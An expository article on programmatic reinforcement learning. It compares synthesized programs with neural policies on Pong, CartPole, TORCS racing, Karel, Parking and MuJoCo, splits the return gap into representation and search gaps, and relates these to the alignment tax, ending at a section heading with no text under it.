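# Can synthesized programs replace neural policies? Return gaps, search costs and their use for AI alignment

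## Programmatic policies, the return gap and the alignment tax

A programmatic policy is a computer program, short enough for a person to read, that chooses what an agent does next. The agent might be a simulated racing car, a robot or a player in a video game. These agents usually have their decision rules in the weights of a neural network, where people can't read them directly. Researchers in programmatic reinforcement learning look for programs that do the same job, either with automated search or, more recently, by having language models write them. This could help with AI safety, because if a program did the job as well as the network, developers could check an agent's rules before letting it act. Whether a program can do as well has to be tested, and the answer varies a lot from task to task.

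### A rule for playing Pong

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action from what it has observed. After each action the environment hands back a reward, which is just a number, and the *return* is the total reward over one episode (a game, a race, an attempt at a task). Many papers discount later rewards, so that the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{k+1}\right]$$

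where $\pi$ is the policy, $R$ the reward at each step and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over luck, such as random starting positions.

Pong makes a convenient example. Two paddles slide up and down opposite edges of the screen and knock a ball back and forth; a miss gives the other side a point, and a perfect game is worth 21. *Code to Control* (2026) includes a controller that scored +18, the middle result of three runs. Its core comes to four lines, with heights measured from the top of the screen:

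```
target = ball height + 5 × ball's vertical speed
if paddle is more than 4 units below target: move up
if paddle is more than 4 units above target: move down
otherwise: stay put
```

The program moves the paddle up if the ball is going to be above it. A reader can work out some of the program's limits from the code, without watching a game. It extends the ball's path in a straight line, so it ignores bounces off the top and bottom walls, and it takes no account of the opponent. A comment in the original code mentions looking ten time steps ahead, but the code uses five, so it is safer to rely on the code than on the comments. The program also depends on a helper function that turns the raw game state into a named ball and a named paddle, so the readable part covers only what happens after those objects have been identified.

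Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) instead starts with a neural network whose weights are random, lets it play, and adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning* (2018) describes a network that learned the game this way from screen images and the score, without being told what a ball was. The trained network is a *neural policy*, a large array of numbers. The paper also examines the network's weights and hidden units before and after training, and notes that their meaning is harder to determine than that of the entries in a lookup table.

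Even a small neural policy can be hard to interpret. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) reports a Pong network that receives six numbers (the heights of both paddles, plus the ball's position and velocity) and still averages a perfect 21 in a custom version of the game after being pruned to 37 parameters. A reader can't tell at a glance from those parameters which inputs matter and when. The same work cites a 2024 finding that some Pong agents had come to rely on the *opponent's* position because their opponent follows the ball. Such an agent can do very well in testing and then fail against an opponent that moves differently. A reader can rule out this dependence in the four-line rule within a few seconds.

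### Languages, sketches and search

To search for programs one has to say which programs count. Researchers do this with a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, define such a language by a grammar: a starting symbol, and rules for replacing symbols until only runnable code remains. The one that Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, use fits on two lines:

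```
E ::= C | if B then C else E
B ::= a weighted sum of the inputs, plus a constant, is at least 0
```

A program `E` is either a controller `C`, which outputs an action, or a test `B` that picks between a controller and a further program. Applying this rule repeatedly gives a chain of if-then-else tests of any length. The search must find both the structure (how many tests, in what arrangement) and the numbers inside it.

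Sometimes very little structure is enough. CartPole is a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found this policy for it:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31·position − 2.1·velocity − 6.6·angle − 2.3·angular velocity > 0
then push left, else push right
```

The program reaches the maximum score of 500. Its largest weight is on the pole's angle, and the signs of the weights make the cart move toward the side the pole leans to. A reader can't tell from the program why a constant is −6.6 rather than −5, so even here "readable" means that a person can follow the rule without necessarily knowing the reason for every constant.

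A *sketch* narrows the language further. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a restricted grammar that encodes what the designer already suspects about a good policy. For a racing car, they supposed that a good driver switches between several standard feedback controllers. They did not know when it should switch or how strongly each controller should react, so the sketch leaves those parts blank and the search fills them in. A good sketch contains a lot of human knowledge, which should be counted among the inputs the method needs.

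Filling the blanks is hard because programs do not change smoothly. Swap a "greater than" for a "less than" and a winning Pong player becomes a hopeless one. Gradient methods, which train neural networks by many tiny improvements, have nothing to hold on to. One could try every structure the grammar allows, but Qiu and Zhu point out that each structure would then need its own training run to set its numbers, and one run may take millions of steps in the environment. Researchers have found several ways round this:

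- Local search edits a program piece by piece and keeps the edits that help.
- *Distillation* first trains a network, the *neural teacher*, and then looks for a program that copies its actions. Copying is easier than learning from reward, since the teacher supplies an answer at every step.
- Relaxation blends many candidate programs into one smooth mixture, trains the mixture with gradients, and extracts a single program at the end. Hu and colleagues show that the extraction can discard branches that were doing useful work.
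- A language model can rewrite the source code after each trial, which is how *EliteTable* (2026) proceeds.

### Why a readable policy has to compete

The safety proposal is to deploy only policies that people can read and verify. Verma and colleagues argued in 2018 that neural networks are hard to interpret or to check for desired properties, which is a concern in safety-critical uses, whereas a program is *interpretable by construction*, meaning that its form makes it readable. A program also suits *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, while testing covers only the inputs someone tried. For example, one can prove that the Pong rule never moves the paddle while it is within four units of its target. A sketch also lets designers exclude some policies before the search begins.

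Such a proof covers only the property that someone specified, and it assumes that the inputs are correct. If the helper function mistakes the score display for the ball, the agent loses even though the proof about the paddle still holds.

Safety is easy if performance does not matter. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) illustrates this with the proposal to "do nothing", which carries no direct risk of catastrophe but does not change what everyone else builds. A restricted agent that nobody wants to use has the same defect, because somebody else deploys the unrestricted one.

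What developers give up to make an AI system safe is usually called the *alignment tax*. The LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra money, developer time and computing power needed to build an aligned system (roughly, one that tries to do what people want) instead of an unaligned one, plus any performance lost. The tax can range from zero, where there is no reason not to align the system, to a loss of all performance, where the choice is between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two broad responses: companies and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers would accept it anyway. Christiano's 2019 talk, which he posted as *AI alignment landscape*, places this within the wider problem of making AI go well. Work on better program search is an attempt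 to reduce the tax.

Hubinger splits the alignment tax into two parts. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the resulting system would be good enough for the uses people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls the first part implementation competitiveness. None of Hubinger's eleven proposals is program search, but both tests apply to it fairly easily. Designing the language, writing the sketch and running the search affect training competitiveness, while a lower return affects performance competitiveness. Because distillation starts from a trained network, a developer has to train the network and run the search, which can never take fewer resources than training the network alone.

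Performing well enough for "uses people want" is also much harder than playing Pong. In what follows, a *capable agent* is a system that handles open-ended work. Agents built on language models now do this when they write software or carry out research tasks over many steps, and some even write policies for other agents. CartPole has four inputs, two actions and an agreed score, whereas open-ended work has no fixed list of inputs and often no agreed score. A program that matches a network on CartPole has therefore met the performance test for CartPole, but not for the systems that worry people.

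### Splitting the return gap

On tasks that do have a score, the lost performance has a simple measure. The *return gap* is the return of a neural policy minus that of the programmatic policy found for the same task. It has two possible causes, which one can separate by adding and subtracting the return of the best program that the language allows:

$$J(\text{neural}) - J(\text{found}) = \big[J(\text{neural}) - J(\text{best})\big] + \big[J(\text{best}) - J(\text{found})\big]$$

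The first bracket is the *representation gap*, which would remain even if search were perfect. The second is the *search gap*, which exists because search missed the best program.

Suppose the network's return is 100, the best program in the language would get 95, and the search finds one that gets 70. The return gap is 30, made up of a representation gap of 5 and a search gap of 25, so a better search could recover most of the loss. If the best program would get only 75, the return gap is still 30, but the representation gap is now 25, and reducing it would require a richer language. A richer language has more programs to search through, and probably longer ones, so closing the representation gap can widen the search gap and make the resulting program harder to read.

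A developer can reduce the search gap by buying more computing power, which in Hubinger's terms exchanges a loss of performance for a higher training cost. More computing power doesn't reduce the representation gap, which remains a loss of performance unless someone changes the language the programs are written in.

The search gap cannot be negative, since no program in the language beats the best one, but the representation gap can, because training a network does not find the best possible policy. If the best program would get 104 against the network's 100, and search finds one that gets 98, the return gap of 2 consists of −4 for representation and +6 for search. Negative representation gaps occur in practice. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) trained decision trees that lapped one simulated race track in a median of 79 seconds,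 compared with 90 for the neural driver. Measured by lap time, the best program in the language must therefore have been better than that network.

*InnateCoder* (2025) uses "representation gap" somewhat differently, for the situation in which the space of programs does not include the teacher's policy. The definition above instead measures a difference in return. A language can lack the teacher's exact policy and still contain another program that scores just as well, in which case the gap in return is zero. The mismatch still causes trouble for distillation, because a teacher that no program can copy may steer the search towards poor regions of the space. Verma and colleagues (2019) use another term, "distillation gap", for the shortfall when copying a network yields a highly suboptimal program.

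*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) bounds the gap between the best policy of any kind and the best program in its language. The bound shrinks exponentially with program depth, given a geometric assumption about how each test divides up the possible situations. No network can beat the best policy of any kind, so the same bound caps the representation gap. However, each extra level of tests can double the number of branches, so a program twenty levels deep could have about a million of them, too many for anyone to read.

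For the second bracket, the 2019 paper proves a bound on how far its method falls short of the best program in the language, averaged over $T$ rounds of training a network and turning it back into a program:

$$O\left(\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise in the estimated gradients, $\beta$ is their bias, and $\epsilon$ is the error made each time a program imitates the network. More rounds shrink $1/T$ but don't reduce $\epsilon$ or $\beta$, so the bound levels off above zero unless the imitation also improves. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, so that any local minimum is also a global minimum, but there is little reason to expect this in car racing.

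Experiments rarely measure the two brackets separately, because that requires $J(\text{best})$, which means solving the search problem completely and proving that the solution is optimal. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) is an exception. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact optimisation method, to compute the provably best decision tree of a limited depth. For trees of depth three, the method took under 2 seconds on a toy problem with 16 states and about 42 minutes on an inventory problem with 101 states and 100 actions. Within a two-hour limit, it proved optimality on 7 of 13 environments, although it found good trees on 12. These problems are much smaller than controlling a simulated robot, whose joint angles vary continuously.

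Everywhere else, papers report only the total return gap. The representation gap can be no larger than this, because the best program is at least as good as the one found. In the first toy case, an experimenter who sees only 100 and 70 can conclude that representation accounts for at most 30. If someone later finds a program in the same language that gets 88, that limit drops to 12. A small gap is therefore good evidence that programs can do the task, but a large gap in an old paper is only weak evidence that they cannot.

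All of this assumes a fair comparison, which is less common than it should be. Rajabpour and colleagues reran well-known experiments and found that some apparent differences between programs and networks came from the setup. The program had received a few selected inputs and the network many, or the reward had encouraged the network to drive recklessly. In Pong, a program that gets "ball" and "paddle" as named objects has a different task from a network that gets pixels. In October 2026, *EliteTable* still listed matched comparisons with neural training as future work.

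### Acting for the network, or explaining it

The programs discussed so far are deployed in place of a network. A program can also serve as a *surrogate*, fitted to imitate a network so that people can study the network while it continues to act.

*Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (2017) used a synthesized program both to explain a Pong network and to replace it. The researchers searched for a program that reproduced how the network positions its paddle when the ball is on its side of the screen. They found a proportional controller, a rule that acts to reduce the vertical distance between paddle and ball. It gives the paddle's position slightly more weight than the ball's, which damps the motion a little. The program is a fairly satisfying explanation, but it scored lower than the network when it played in its place. The researchers attributed the lower score to the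 hand-made detector that supplied the program's inputs, which did not capture everything the network had learned to detect.

For a replacement, that lower score is the return gap, and it counts directly against the proposal. For a surrogate, it does not reduce performance, because the network still chooses the actions. A surrogate needs high *fidelity*, which measures how often it chooses the same action as the agent it imitates. A surrogate with 98% fidelity could be a very good guide to ordinary play and still be wrong in the rare situations that an auditor cares about, and any proof about it applies only to the surrogate. A replacement does not have this weakness, since people check the same code that chooses the actions.

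## Imitating a neural driver in TORCS

In an early test of whether programs can replace neural networks, Verma and colleagues (2018) applied *neurally directed program search* (NDPS) to TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator). NDPS distils a neural driver into a short program. TORCS can supply up to 89 sensor readings, of which they used 29. They used a practice mode without pit stops or other race strategy, so the policy only had to control the accelerator and steering.

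### A driver that reads two sensors

NDPS needs a neural teacher and a sketch. The researchers trained the teacher with deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG), a deep RL method for actions that vary continuously, such as the angle of a steering wheel. Their sketch allowed programs that switch between *PID controllers*. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller is a standard engineering tool for holding some quantity at a target, as cruise control does with a car's speed. It adds up three terms:

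$$\text{action} = c_1(\text{target} - \text{reading}) + c_2\sum_{\text{last 5}}(\text{target} - \text{reading}) + c_3(\text{previous reading} - \text{latest reading})$$

The first term grows with the current error. The sum grows if the error persists, which corrects small steady offsets, and the last term acts against rapid changes so that the quantity doesn't overshoot. The search filled in the sensors, the constants and the switching tests in four steps:

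1. The neural driver completes a lap while the researchers record its sensor readings and actions.
2. The algorithm lists program templates, which have blanks where the constants go, and tries shorter ones first. It fills the blanks by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier guesses to pick the next one, and looks for the smallest difference between the program's actions and the network's. Several close imitators then drive on the track, and the one with the highest reward becomes the starting program.
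3. The program drives a lap. For every situation it gets into, the network supplies the action it would have taken, and these pairs join the data.
4. The algorithm tries templates that resemble the current program, refits their constants and keeps the closest imitator. It goes back to step 3 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is included because a program that copies the network with small errors ends up in situations the network never encounters, such as heading for a wall. Recordings of the network's own laps don't show how to recover from them.

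This is the acceleration program that the search found on a track called Aalborg, rewritten with simpler names:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then target = 0.44
else target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − RPM)
             + 0.01 × sum of (target − RPM) over the last 5 readings
             + 48.79 × (previous RPM − latest RPM)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's position relative to the centre line, and `RPM` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program's target engine speed is 0.44 when the car is very close to the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The matching steering program is a single PID controller that holds `TrackPos` at zero, so the whole driver uses 2 of the 29 sensors.

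Neither sensor measures the road ahead, so the car can react to a bend only once it has started to drift. It therefore needs a speed that is safe in the sharpest bend on the track. On CG-Speedway-1, an easier track, the search found programs with the same structure but engine targets of 0.64 and 0.60.

### How much slower the program is

The table gives lap times in seconds and the average reward per time step. The lower rows show versions of NDPS with one part removed.

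| Driver | CG-Speedway-1: lap | Reward | Aalborg: lap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural driver (DDPG) | 54.27 | 118.39 | 109.66 | 71.23 |
| NDPS | 61.56 | 115.32 | 158.87 | 54.91 |
| NDPS without if-tests | 61.60 | 115.25 | 165.13 | 52.81 |
| No neural teacher | 127.09 | 58.72 | none in 12 hours | – |
| No states from the program's own driving | none in 12 hours | – | none in 12 hours | – |
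| No sketch | none in 12 hours | – | none in 12 hours | – |

A lap takes the program 13% longer than the network on CG-Speedway-1 and 45% longer on Aalborg. The gap in reward is smaller, at 3.07 points (2.6%) and 16.32 points (23%). The reason lies in the reward function, which Rajabpour and colleagues write out as

$$r = \beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

where $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the centre line, with $\beta = 1$ in the original experiments. A driver gains by going fast and loses by pointing the wrong way or drifting wide. The network is faster but swerves more. On CG-Speedway-1 the standard deviation of its steering was 0.60, compared with 0.13 for the program, so it gives back some of what its speed earns.

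The choice of average also matters. Multiplying each average reward by the lap time gives a rough total for one lap. By that measure the program is 10 to 12% ahead on both tracks, because it drives more slowly and so collects rewards for longer. Lap time is the more sensible measure for a race.

Removing parts of NDPS shows how much help the search needs. Without the sketch, 12 hours of search produced no program that could finish on either track. The full language contains every program the sketch allows, including the ones NDPS found, so this failure is entirely due to the search gap. Without a teacher, the search found a program for CG-Speedway-1 that took more than twice as long as the network, and none for Aalborg. With a teacher but without step 3, so that the teacher only demonstrated its own laps, the search found no program for either track, a worse result on CG-Speedway-1 than with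 no teacher.

The if-tests contribute little. Removing them adds 0.04 seconds to the lap time on CG-Speedway-1 and 6 seconds on Aalborg. Verma and colleagues attribute differences of under a second on CG-Speedway-1 to starting positions. On Aalborg, the version without tests is 55 seconds slower than the network, so switching between controllers recovers about a ninth of the loss. The search could use up to five nested tests, but when two programs' lap times were within a second of each other, it kept the program with fewer tests. The Aalborg program has one test for acceleration, and its two branches differ only in the engine target.

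The TORCS results can't show how much of the remaining gap a better search would remove, but the same researchers' results on smaller tasks suggest it could be a lot. On a version of CartPole with a maximum score of 200, the network averaged 197.5. The program scored 143 when Bayesian optimisation chose its constants and 183 when a constraint solver chose them. The language was the same both times, so at least 40 of the 54 points between the first program and the network were search gap. The solver works well when there are only two or three possible actions, but it did not scale to continuous steering and acceleration, so the researchers used only Bayesian optimisation on TORCS.

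### Training the teacher and the program together

An ordinary neural teacher may drive in ways that no PID program can copy. In 2019 Verma and colleagues addressed this with PROPEL (imitation-projected programmatic reinforcement learning). PROPEL begins with a program $\pi$ and trains a network $f$ to add a correction to it, so that in situation $s$ the car's action is

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

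where $\lambda$ is a small number. Only the network changes during this training. Distillation then turns the corrected driver $h$ into a new program, and the next round starts from that one. Because the correction is small, the teacher stays close to something the language can express.

The researchers built one version with switched PID controllers (PROPELPROG) and one with regression trees (PROPELTREE), which choose an output number by testing the inputs in sequence. They compared these with DDPG, NDPS and VIPER, a method that distils a finished network into a tree. They ran each method 25 times on each of five tracks, and the policies now controlled the brake as well. Each entry below gives the median best lap time in seconds across the runs, followed by the share of runs that crashed. There is no lap time where more than half the runs crashed.

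| Track | DDPG | NDPS | VIPER | PROPELPROG | PROPELTREE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 78.82 / 0.24 | 108.25 / 0.24 | 83.60 / 0.24 | 93.67 / 0.04 | 78.33 / 0.04 |
| E-Road | 89.71 / 0.28 | 126.80 / 0.28 | 87.53 / 0.28 | 119.17 / 0.04 | 79.39 / 0.04 |
| Aalborg | 101.06 / 0.40 | 163.25 / 0.40 | 110.57 / 0.40 | 147.28 / 0.12 | 109.83 / 0.16 |
| Ruudskogen | – / 0.68 | – / 0.68 | – / 0.68 | 124.58 / 0.16 | 118.80 / 0.24 |
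| Alpine-2 | – / 0.92 | – / 0.92 | – / 0.92 | 256.59 / 0.16 | 236.01 / 0.36 |

DDPG, NDPS and VIPER have identical crash ratios on every track. NDPS and VIPER copy a finished network, so if the network can't complete a track, they have no successful driving to copy. Replacing a network with a program distilled this way gives a developer code that people can check, but the car crashes just as often.

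The trees were nearly as fast as DDPG. PROPELTREE matched it on G-Track, was 12% faster on E-Road and 9% slower on Aalborg, while PROPELPROG was 19%, 33% and 46% slower on the same tracks. VIPER's trees, which imitate a fixed teacher, were within 10% of DDPG on all three. Much of the trees' advantage over PROPELPROG probably comes from not having to behave like a PID controller. Lap times don't measure a tree's size or whether a person could read it.

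These medians count a crash as an infinitely long lap, so crashes raise them. On Aalborg, 10 of the 25 networks crashed, so the median of 101 seconds is the thirteenth-fastest time among only 15 finishers. The typical network that finished was probably faster, and the programs probably trail it by more than the difference in medians. The tree's win on E-Road also partly reflects reliability, since 7 networks crashed there but only 1 tree did.

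PROPEL's better search recovered much of what NDPS had lost. The clearest case is Mountain-Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. DDPG scored 97, NDPS 67 and PROPELPROG 96. PROPEL uses a simplified version of the NDPS language, so nearly all of the NDPS shortfall on this task was search gap. On Pendulum, which requires swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there, the gap to DDPG fell from 303 points to 55 with PID programs and to 6 with trees.

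On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, DDPG crashed in 17 and 23 of its 25 runs, while PROPELPROG crashed in 4 on each track. However, PROPEL had a head start, because its first program was a hand-written PID controller. This controller was very slow, taking 313 seconds to lap G-Track, but it never crashed on any of the five tracks. When the researchers started PROPEL from a DDPG network instead, its crash ratios on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 were 0.68 and 0.92, the same as DDPG's.

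Starting from a hand-written controller mostly made PROPELPROG more reliable, but sometimes made it slower. On E-Road, its median lap was 119 seconds with the hand-written start and 108 with the neural one. DDPG didn't start from the hand-written controller, and the comparison doesn't include a network that did. The results on the two hard tracks are therefore good evidence for starting from a safe controller, but weak evidence that programs drive better than networks.

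### Driving on unfamiliar tracks

Slower laps might be acceptable if the policy copes better with new situations. Verma and colleagues reported a large advantage of this kind in 2018. Programs trained on CG-Speedway-1 completed two tracks they had not seen in training, and programs trained on Aalborg completed two others. The neural drivers crashed on all four, after between 1.6 and 3.2 kilometres.

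The programs also coped better than the network with faulty sensors. The researchers randomly blocked `RPM` and `TrackPos`, the two sensors the programs rely on. At a blocking probability of 50%, the program covered 1,976 metres on CG-Speedway-1 before crashing, and the network covered 21 metres. At 90%, the program covered 200 metres and the network 17.

The 2019 transfer results, with 25 runs per method, are less one-sided. Training on one of the five tracks and testing on another gives 20 cases. PROPELPROG usually finished in 10 of them, PROPELTREE in 5 and DDPG in 2. This count is a little unfair to DDPG, which usually crashed on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 even when it trained there, so it was unlikely to transfer from them. Without the cases that start from those two tracks, the counts are 5, 3 and 2 out of 12. DDPG was faster than PROPELPROG in both cases where it finished. After training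 on Aalborg, for example, DDPG lapped G-Track in 91 seconds and PROPELPROG in 201. PROPELTREE did better, and after training on E-Road it lapped G-Track in 84 seconds, against 92 for DDPG.

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs transferred better because they drove slowly, which left a margin for error on bends sharper than those in training. To test this, they kept the 29 sensors and the DDPG method but cut $\beta$ in the reward from 1 to 0.5. When the car points straight along the road, the reward is $V(\beta - |d|)$, so extra speed raises it only while $|d|$ is below $\beta$. The lower, more cautious setting therefore gives the driver a reason to slow down sooner when it drifts toward the edge of the track.

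The next table compares their cautious networks' lap times, in seconds, with the 2018 results. The last column shows how many networks finished, out of those that had learned to lap the training track.

| Track | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 62 | 54 | 77 | – |
| CG track 2 | 101 | crash | 108 | 10 of 13 |
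| E-Road | 112 | crash | 114 | 9 of 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 159 | 110 | 144 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 197 | crash | 193 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 200 | crash | 166 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the networks trained with the cautious reward transferred, and those from Aalborg were faster on the new tracks than the programs were. But the cautious networks were slower on their training tracks than networks trained without that reward, so the return gap depends on which network the program is compared with. On Aalborg, the program is 45% slower than a network that crashes on other tracks, but only about 10% slower than one that transfers. On CG-Speedway-1, the program is faster than the cautious network.

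The cautious networks were hard to obtain. Only 13 of 30 training runs on CG-Speedway-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg produced a driver that could complete a lap, and the researchers tested only those. Of all training runs, about 3 in 10 produced a network that could finish a given new track. A developer can identify and discard networks that fail on the training track, so most of these failures mean extra training runs. The 3 or 4 networks out of 13 that passed on CG-Speedway-1 and then crashed on a new track are more worrying, because nothing in their training-track results distinguished them from the others. The NDPS programs finished in every case, but there were only three.

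Rajabpour and colleagues also conjecture that NDPS and PROPEL programs would stop transferring if the search found versions that did better on the training track. If they are right, the programs are robust partly because the search failed to find those versions, and better search would remove that robustness. That would be a problem for the safety proposal, which needs programs that are both fast and dependable.

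The 2019 results fit the conjecture, since the trees were faster than the PID programs and transferred in half as many cases. But trees can also use irrelevant sensors more freely than PID programs can, so speed may not be the whole explanation. Speed is even less likely to explain the blocked-sensor results, because a car that crashes after 21 metres has barely started moving.

### The same check on Karel and Parking

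Earlier results on the other two benchmarks that Rajabpour and colleagues revisited also favoured programs. One of them, Karel, is a grid world in which a robot moves, turns, and picks up or puts down markers. In 2021 the developers of LEAPS, a program-search method, trained policies on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested them on 100×100 grids, where the programs did much better than the networks.

However, the programs and the networks did not always have the same inputs. A Karel program can check only its immediate surroundings, such as whether the cell in front is clear. One network saw the entire grid. Another saw only the nearby cells and had a recurrent memory (an LSTM), which is harder to train.

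Rajabpour's group gave a small, plain network the same local view as the programs, plus the robot's last action. This added input matters on a staircase, for example, where the nearby cells can look the same whether the robot is going up or down. The group trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used deep RL method. Each entry below gives the average return on the small grid, then on the 100×100 grid. A return of 1 is perfect.

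| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.00 |
| Network, whole grid | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 |
| Network, local view and LSTM | 0.13 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.15 | 0.36 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.02 |
| Network, local view and last action | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

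The plain network matched or beat LEAPS everywhere. In Maze, an agent that sees only the cells around it can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. An agent that sees the whole grid has many more patterns to learn, and some of them hold only on small grids. Programs in the DSL couldn't learn those patterns because they had no access to most of the grid, so their transfer is partly due to the choice of inputs.

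A narrow view also hurt performance on the small version of Harvester, where the network that saw the whole grid scored 0.90 and the one with the local view scored 0.59.

In Parking, the agent has to steer out of a space between two parked cars. The space measures 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The programs here are small state machines that switch between modes such as "forward and left" and "back and right" when a condition is met, such as the car in front being too close. The networks were deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate.

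On average, the networks solved 86% of the training positions and 18% of the test positions, while the programs solved 26% and 16%. For a developer who needs a policy that always works, the more relevant result is that 2 of the 30 programs solved all 100 test positions. None of the 15 networks did, although 6 had solved all 100 training positions.

In the 2025 preprint, Rajabpour and colleagues concluded that programs transferred slightly better on Parking and that both kinds of policy were unreliable. The abstract of the 2026 ICML version, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, makes the stronger claim that networks can match or exceed the programs' transfer on all three benchmarks. For Parking, the preprint's results support this claim only for the average success rate.

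### When the form of the policy does matter

*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL* sets two conditions for a type of policy to handle out-of-distribution (OOD) situations, meaning those unlike the ones in training. The set of possible policies must include one that works in the new situations, and the search must be able to find it. These conditions resemble the split between representation gap and search gap, but they concern new situations instead of the training task. The paper argues that the DSLs and the networks can express much the same policies on TORCS, Karel and Parking. The networks needed only a change in training to find the policies that transfer.

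On this account, programs should have a real advantage where the solution needs something that networks learn badly. Rajabpour and colleagues built a task called SparseMaze as an example. Its corridors are two cells wide, so there isn't always a wall to follow, and an agent looking for the shortest route has to remember where it has been. Textbook algorithms do this with a stack or a queue, which lists the cells to visit next. Networks can in principle represent these structures but have trouble learning them.

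The researchers trained 30 recurrent networks on 20×20-cell mazes. Their average return was 0.09 at that size and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes. The researchers used FunSearch to find a program. In this method, a language model repeatedly rewrites code, and versions are kept or discarded based on their return. After 21 rounds the model, Qwen 2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, had written *breadth-first search*, which examines all cells one step from the start, then all cells two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program solved every test maze at both sizes.

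This comparison has the same kind of flaw that the researchers found in the older papers. The Python program read the position of every wall and the goal directly from the simulator and planned its whole route before the robot moved, while the network had to find its way from what it sensed nearby. A robot with only the local view couldn't run breadth-first search as written, because the algorithm jumps between distant cells as it explores. Rajabpour's group acknowledge the jumping and call the experiment, a single run of FunSearch, a proof of concept. It does show that a language model can produce an algorithm that, given the map, works on mazes of any size. Someone would have to give the network the map as well to find out whether it would still fail.

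## Fitting formulas and small programs to MuJoCo robots

A driver in TORCS sets a steering angle and an accelerator, while a robot with legs needs a torque, or turning force, for every motor at every time step. Each torque can take any value within a range, so a search has to find the right numbers as well as the right program structure. If the structure is good but the numbers are slightly wrong, the robot falls over, and a search that scores programs only on that outcome may discard the structure.

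Most researchers test this kind of control in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that models joints, motors and contact with the ground. Its standard robots include:

- HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motors
- Ant, which has four legs and eight motors
- Hopper, a single leg with three motors
- Humanoid, which has 17 motors

The robots earn reward for moving forward and lose a little for the force they use. Ant, Hopper and Humanoid also earn reward at every timestep until they fall, which ends the episode.

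The simplest controller is linear, so each torque is a weighted sum of the sensor readings plus a constant. Hopper has 11 readings in the usual version, so a linear controller for it contains 36 numbers. HalfCheetah needs 108. Humanoid has 376 readings and needs 6,409. On a large robot, even a program with a trivial structure can contain too many numbers for a person to read.

### A network that writes formulas

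Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning*, looked for policies that are short mathematical formulas, one for each motor. They trained a recurrent neural network to write the formulas one symbol at a time. The network writes a batch of formulas, and each controls the robot for some episodes. Training then uses only the best-scoring formulas, making them more likely, because only the single best formula matters in the end. A separate optimiser then adjusts the constants.

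Robots with several motors need an extra procedure called anchoring. At first, an ordinary neural network controls all the motors. The search finds a formula for one motor while the network controls the others, fixes that formula, and moves to the next motor until every motor has a formula. The final policy contains no network, but a developer still has to train one for the search.

The 2021 paper claims that these formulas beat seven deep RL methods across eight tasks, in both average rank and average normalised reward. None of the eight tasks runs in MuJoCo. One of the hardest is a Hopper from PyBullet, a different physics simulator with its own version of the robot. Returns from the two Hoppers are not comparable. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used deep RL method for continuous actions, scores about 3,600 on one and 2,600 on the other.

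The ranking changed when *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the formulas' returns from the 2021 paper with those of tuned networks, using the best of three runs for each network method. Three of the seven network methods ranked above the 2021 formulas on average. On the PyBullet Hopper, the formulas scored 2,122 and the best network 2,744, although the formulas were selected from nine training runs.

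The same comparison includes a method that needs less computation, which fits formulas to the best network's recorded actions. It failed on almost every task, with a return of 47 on Hopper and 637 on a double pendulum, where the networks scored about 9,360. It probably failed for the same reason NDPS did in TORCS when its data came only from the network's own laps.

### Training the formula directly

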